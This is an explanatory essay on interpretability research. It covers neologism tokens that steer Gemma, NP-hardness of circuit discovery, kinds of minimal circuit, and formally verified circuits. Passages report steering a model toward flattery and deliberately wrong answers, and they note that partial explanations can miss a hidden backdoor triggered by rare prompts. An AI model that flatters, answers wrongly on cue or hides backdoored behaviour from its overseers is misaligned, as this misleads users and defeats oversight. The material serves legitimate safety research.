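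The theory of deep learning is still far from complete. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that the known regularities of deep learning usually hold only in closely related settings. For instance, more computing power tends to improve performance, and models retrained on new data tend to forget old data. The law of gravity, by contrast, applies both to objects on the ground and to the Moon. Nguyen adds that successes in AI usually come from experiments and rarely from confirming a theoretical prediction.

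### Coining words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree that people can learn machine concepts but doubt that existing words can express them. They expect a model's concept to differ from a person's even when the two seem the same, as with the sentiment of a text. A researcher who labels a neuron a "sentiment neuron" may therefore assume too much about it, and a new label would be a reminder that its concept is only partly familiar.

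One argument for coining new words, even though people can always use a longer description, is that a person who lacked the word "house" would have to describe a house every time and couldn't form words such as "houseboat". Another is that models that surpass people will probably move away from human concepts rather than come to share them, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what such models can do.

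To add a word to a model, the researchers create a new token and train only its embedding, leaving all other weights fixed. For example, they might add "Give me a ___ answer" to many questions, with the new word in the gap, and adjust the embedding until the model gives one-sentence answers. If nobody uses the word, the model behaves exactly as before.

One early test used a new word for variety. When Google's Gemma guesses a number from 1 to 9 without the word in its prompt, it usually picks 5 or 7, so 100 guesses include a randomly chosen number only about 20 per cent of the time. Ten random guesses would include it 69 per cent of the time. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

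They also tried to learn a concept from the model by training a word on the responses that Gemma had rated highest and lowest. When they asked for "extremely" good responses in this sense, Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good, Gemma refused, which fits its tendency to give refusals low ratings.

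Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested new words for seven concepts in a version of Gemma with 4 billion parameters. They also asked the model what each word meant, then replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description or one of its suggested synonyms. The table shows how far each version of the prompt moved the answers from the model's ordinary ones (0 per cent) towards the training examples (100 per cent). For short answers, 0 per cent means the usual 787 words and 100 per cent means 90 words.

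| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions work surprisingly well, given that the training data didn't include any. They can also fail, as with frequent use of "like", where the new word had its full effect but the model's description had less than a third of that effect.

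An explanation can be accurate enough to control a model and still mislead a human reader. In an informal experiment, Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produces one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same request reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4. Both models gave shorter answers, but few people would guess that "lack" is a request for brevity.

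In most of these tests, the researchers taught the model a concept they already understood. That is good evidence that a new word can be used to control a model, but weaker evidence that one can help people understand the model. Only the word for Gemma's idea of "good" conveyed a concept from the model to people, and that concept, a preference for answers over refusals, is a familiar one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

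### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Even if people could understand every concept in a network, they would still have to find its mechanisms. Computational complexity theory is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For problems classed as NP-hard, no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

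In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet, Pérez and Subercaseaux (2020) used complexity theory to compare types of model. They asked, among other things, how few inputs must change to reverse a decision. A computer can answer this quickly for a linear classifier, but the problem is NP-hard for a network with hidden layers. Their work concerns explanations of single decisions in terms of the inputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked similar questions about a network's internal parts.

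In a typical query, a computer is given a network, an input and a number k, and must decide whether some circuit of at most k neurons produces the same output as the whole network on that input. Finding such a circuit can be very hard, even though the computer can easily check a proposed one by running it.

Suppose a network has seven neurons that contribute 2, 3, 4, 5, 12, 34 and −51 to the output, which is therefore 9. We want a circuit of at most six neurons that gives exactly 9. A circuit that includes −51 needs all six other neurons to reach 9, which makes it too large. Without −51, we have to find some of the remaining numbers that add up to 9, such as 4 and 5. With seven neurons we could try all 128 combinations, but with 100 there would be about 10³⁰. Finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total is an NP-hard problem, and a method that could always find such a circuit quickly,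 or show that none exists, would solve that problem quickly too.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that many circuit queries are intractable for networks made of MLP layers. Many remain intractable even if certain properties of the network or circuit are kept small, or if an approximate answer is enough.

These worst-case results show that some networks make the query hard, but not that trained networks are among them. The example above is hard for a large network only if the contributions are very long numbers that have to match exactly. If they were whole numbers below 1,000, a computer could find the answer quickly by keeping a table of the reachable totals. Engineers regularly solve large NP-hard problems because the cases they meet have helpful structure, but nobody has proved that trained networks have such structure.

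If most computer scientists are right, the results rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network. In a related argument from philosophy, Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that no general procedure can find the best explanation for every network and purpose, so researchers always have to rely on some assumptions about what they are looking for.

### Settling for less than the smallest circuit

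Researchers can also ask for less. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four kinds of minimal circuit and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be 0 or 1, and six parts:

- Part 1 outputs x₂.
- Parts 2 and 3 both output x₁.
- Parts 4 and 5 both output 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.
- Part 6 always outputs 0.

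The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other out, and so do parts 4 and 5, so the output is always x₂. The four definitions accept different circuits:

- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one part it can't do without. Parts 1 to 5 qualify, because removing part 1 changes the output.
- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single part breaks it. Parts 1, 2 and 3 qualify, although parts 2 and 3 could be removed together.
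- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of parts breaks it. Parts 2 and 4 qualify, because together they give x₂ and neither does so alone.
- A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest of all, which here is part 1.

The weaker kinds are much easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues showed how to find a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search. If a computer adds the parts in a fixed order, the circuit is wrong at the start and right at the end, so at some point adding one part makes it right. In a network with 1,000 parts, the computer can find such a point in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range. Finding a locally minimal circuit may take roughly a million tests, and checking every possible circuit would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

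A simple search that removes parts one at a time can miss groups of parts that cancel out. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts never breaks a correct circuit. The toy network fails this condition, because part 1 is correct alone but wrong together with part 2. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a strict enough circuit test always meets the condition. A stricter test of faithfulness can therefore make both the search and its result more reliable.

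### Circuits with a guarantee

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, which can miss failures on inputs very close to the ones tested. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and the proposed circuit keeps only the first term. Both give 0.9 at x = 0.9, but at x = 1.1 the network gives 1.2 and the circuit gives 1.1.

To rule out such failures, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They use a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's outputs for every input in a continuous range. The circuit passes if the verifier proves that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount.

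They compared this method with ordinary sampling on four image-recognition tasks, using 100 circuits for each. The circuits were made of neurons in the handwritten-digit task and of convolutional filters, which look for the same pattern all over an image, in the other three. A circuit counted as "robust" if it stayed close enough to the network under all small changes to the images.

| Task | Parts (sampling) | Parts (verified) | Robust (sampling) | Robust (verified) | Time per verified circuit |
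|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 100% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 100% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 100% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 100% | 3 minutes |

The verified circuits are robust by design, but the sampled ones failed surprisingly often. Adding one to three parts on average was enough to fix them. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the activations of the removed parts instead of the images. Of the circuits found by fixing those activations at zero or at their average, between 33 and 63 per cent passed this test. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen the same weakness in a language model, where an adversarial search broke a six-part circuit.

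However, sampling takes less than a second per circuit, and the networks are small and come from the standard benchmarks of verification research. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantee also covers only small changes to particular images. It shows that the outputs agree, but a person still has to work out what the remaining filters do.

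### Is partial understanding enough?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the search for complete mechanisms is a mistake because large models are complex systems that nobody can reduce to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They agree with Lillicrap and Kording about compression but recommend a different response, which is to study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to monitor and steer models.

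The interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved away from complete reverse engineering for more practical reasons, which Neel Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now prefers to choose a concrete safety problem, find a task that measures progress on it and try the simplest method first. Part of the background was that SAE probes had failed to beat linear ones. Barez and colleagues list this pragmatic approach and the ambitious one as separate research orientations, each with its own goals and assumptions.

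Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also set a goal short of full understanding. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

The pragmatic view is convincing when researchers know what they are looking for. A doctor can diagnose a broken arm without a complete theory of the body. But partial understanding is less reassuring if the danger is a behaviour that nobody has thought of. An explanation that is right for 99.9 per cent of prompts could still be wrong for every prompt that triggers a hidden backdoor, if those prompts make up less than one in 1,000. The weak form of explanatory optimism has the same problem, because explaining most of a model's behaviour may leave out the dangerous part.

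Even a complete account of a model might not be enough to predict what it does in use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a model from the system built around it, which may use tools or combine several models. They compare groups of AI agents to a flock of birds, whose movements are hard to explain by studying one bird.

### Can machines do the understanding for us?

Lillicrap and Kording mention the possibility that people will never understand such networks but superhuman AI will. Researchers already delegate parts of the work to language models, which wrote the programs that Hayes and colleagues used to predict attention and the conditions that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used to describe single weights.

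Whether this counts as understanding depends on what people gain from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that predicts without explaining to an oracle, which people can trust only because of outside evidence such as its track record. An AI system that rated another system safe for reasons nobody could follow would be an oracle in this sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that people could come to live in a world built on knowledge no human has.

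People can rely on a verifier's result without reading each step of its calculation, as long as the verifier is sound and they understand the property it has proved. This works for a claim such as "the two outputs never differ by more than 0.1", but not yet for "this model is honest", because nobody has stated that claim precisely enough for a verifier to check.

For claims like this, people would have to rely on explanations in ordinary language, and the experiment with "lack" shows how those can go wrong. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested whether a description changes a model's behaviour in the right way. To find out whether the description also helps people, researchers would have to give it to them and test what they can predict from it.
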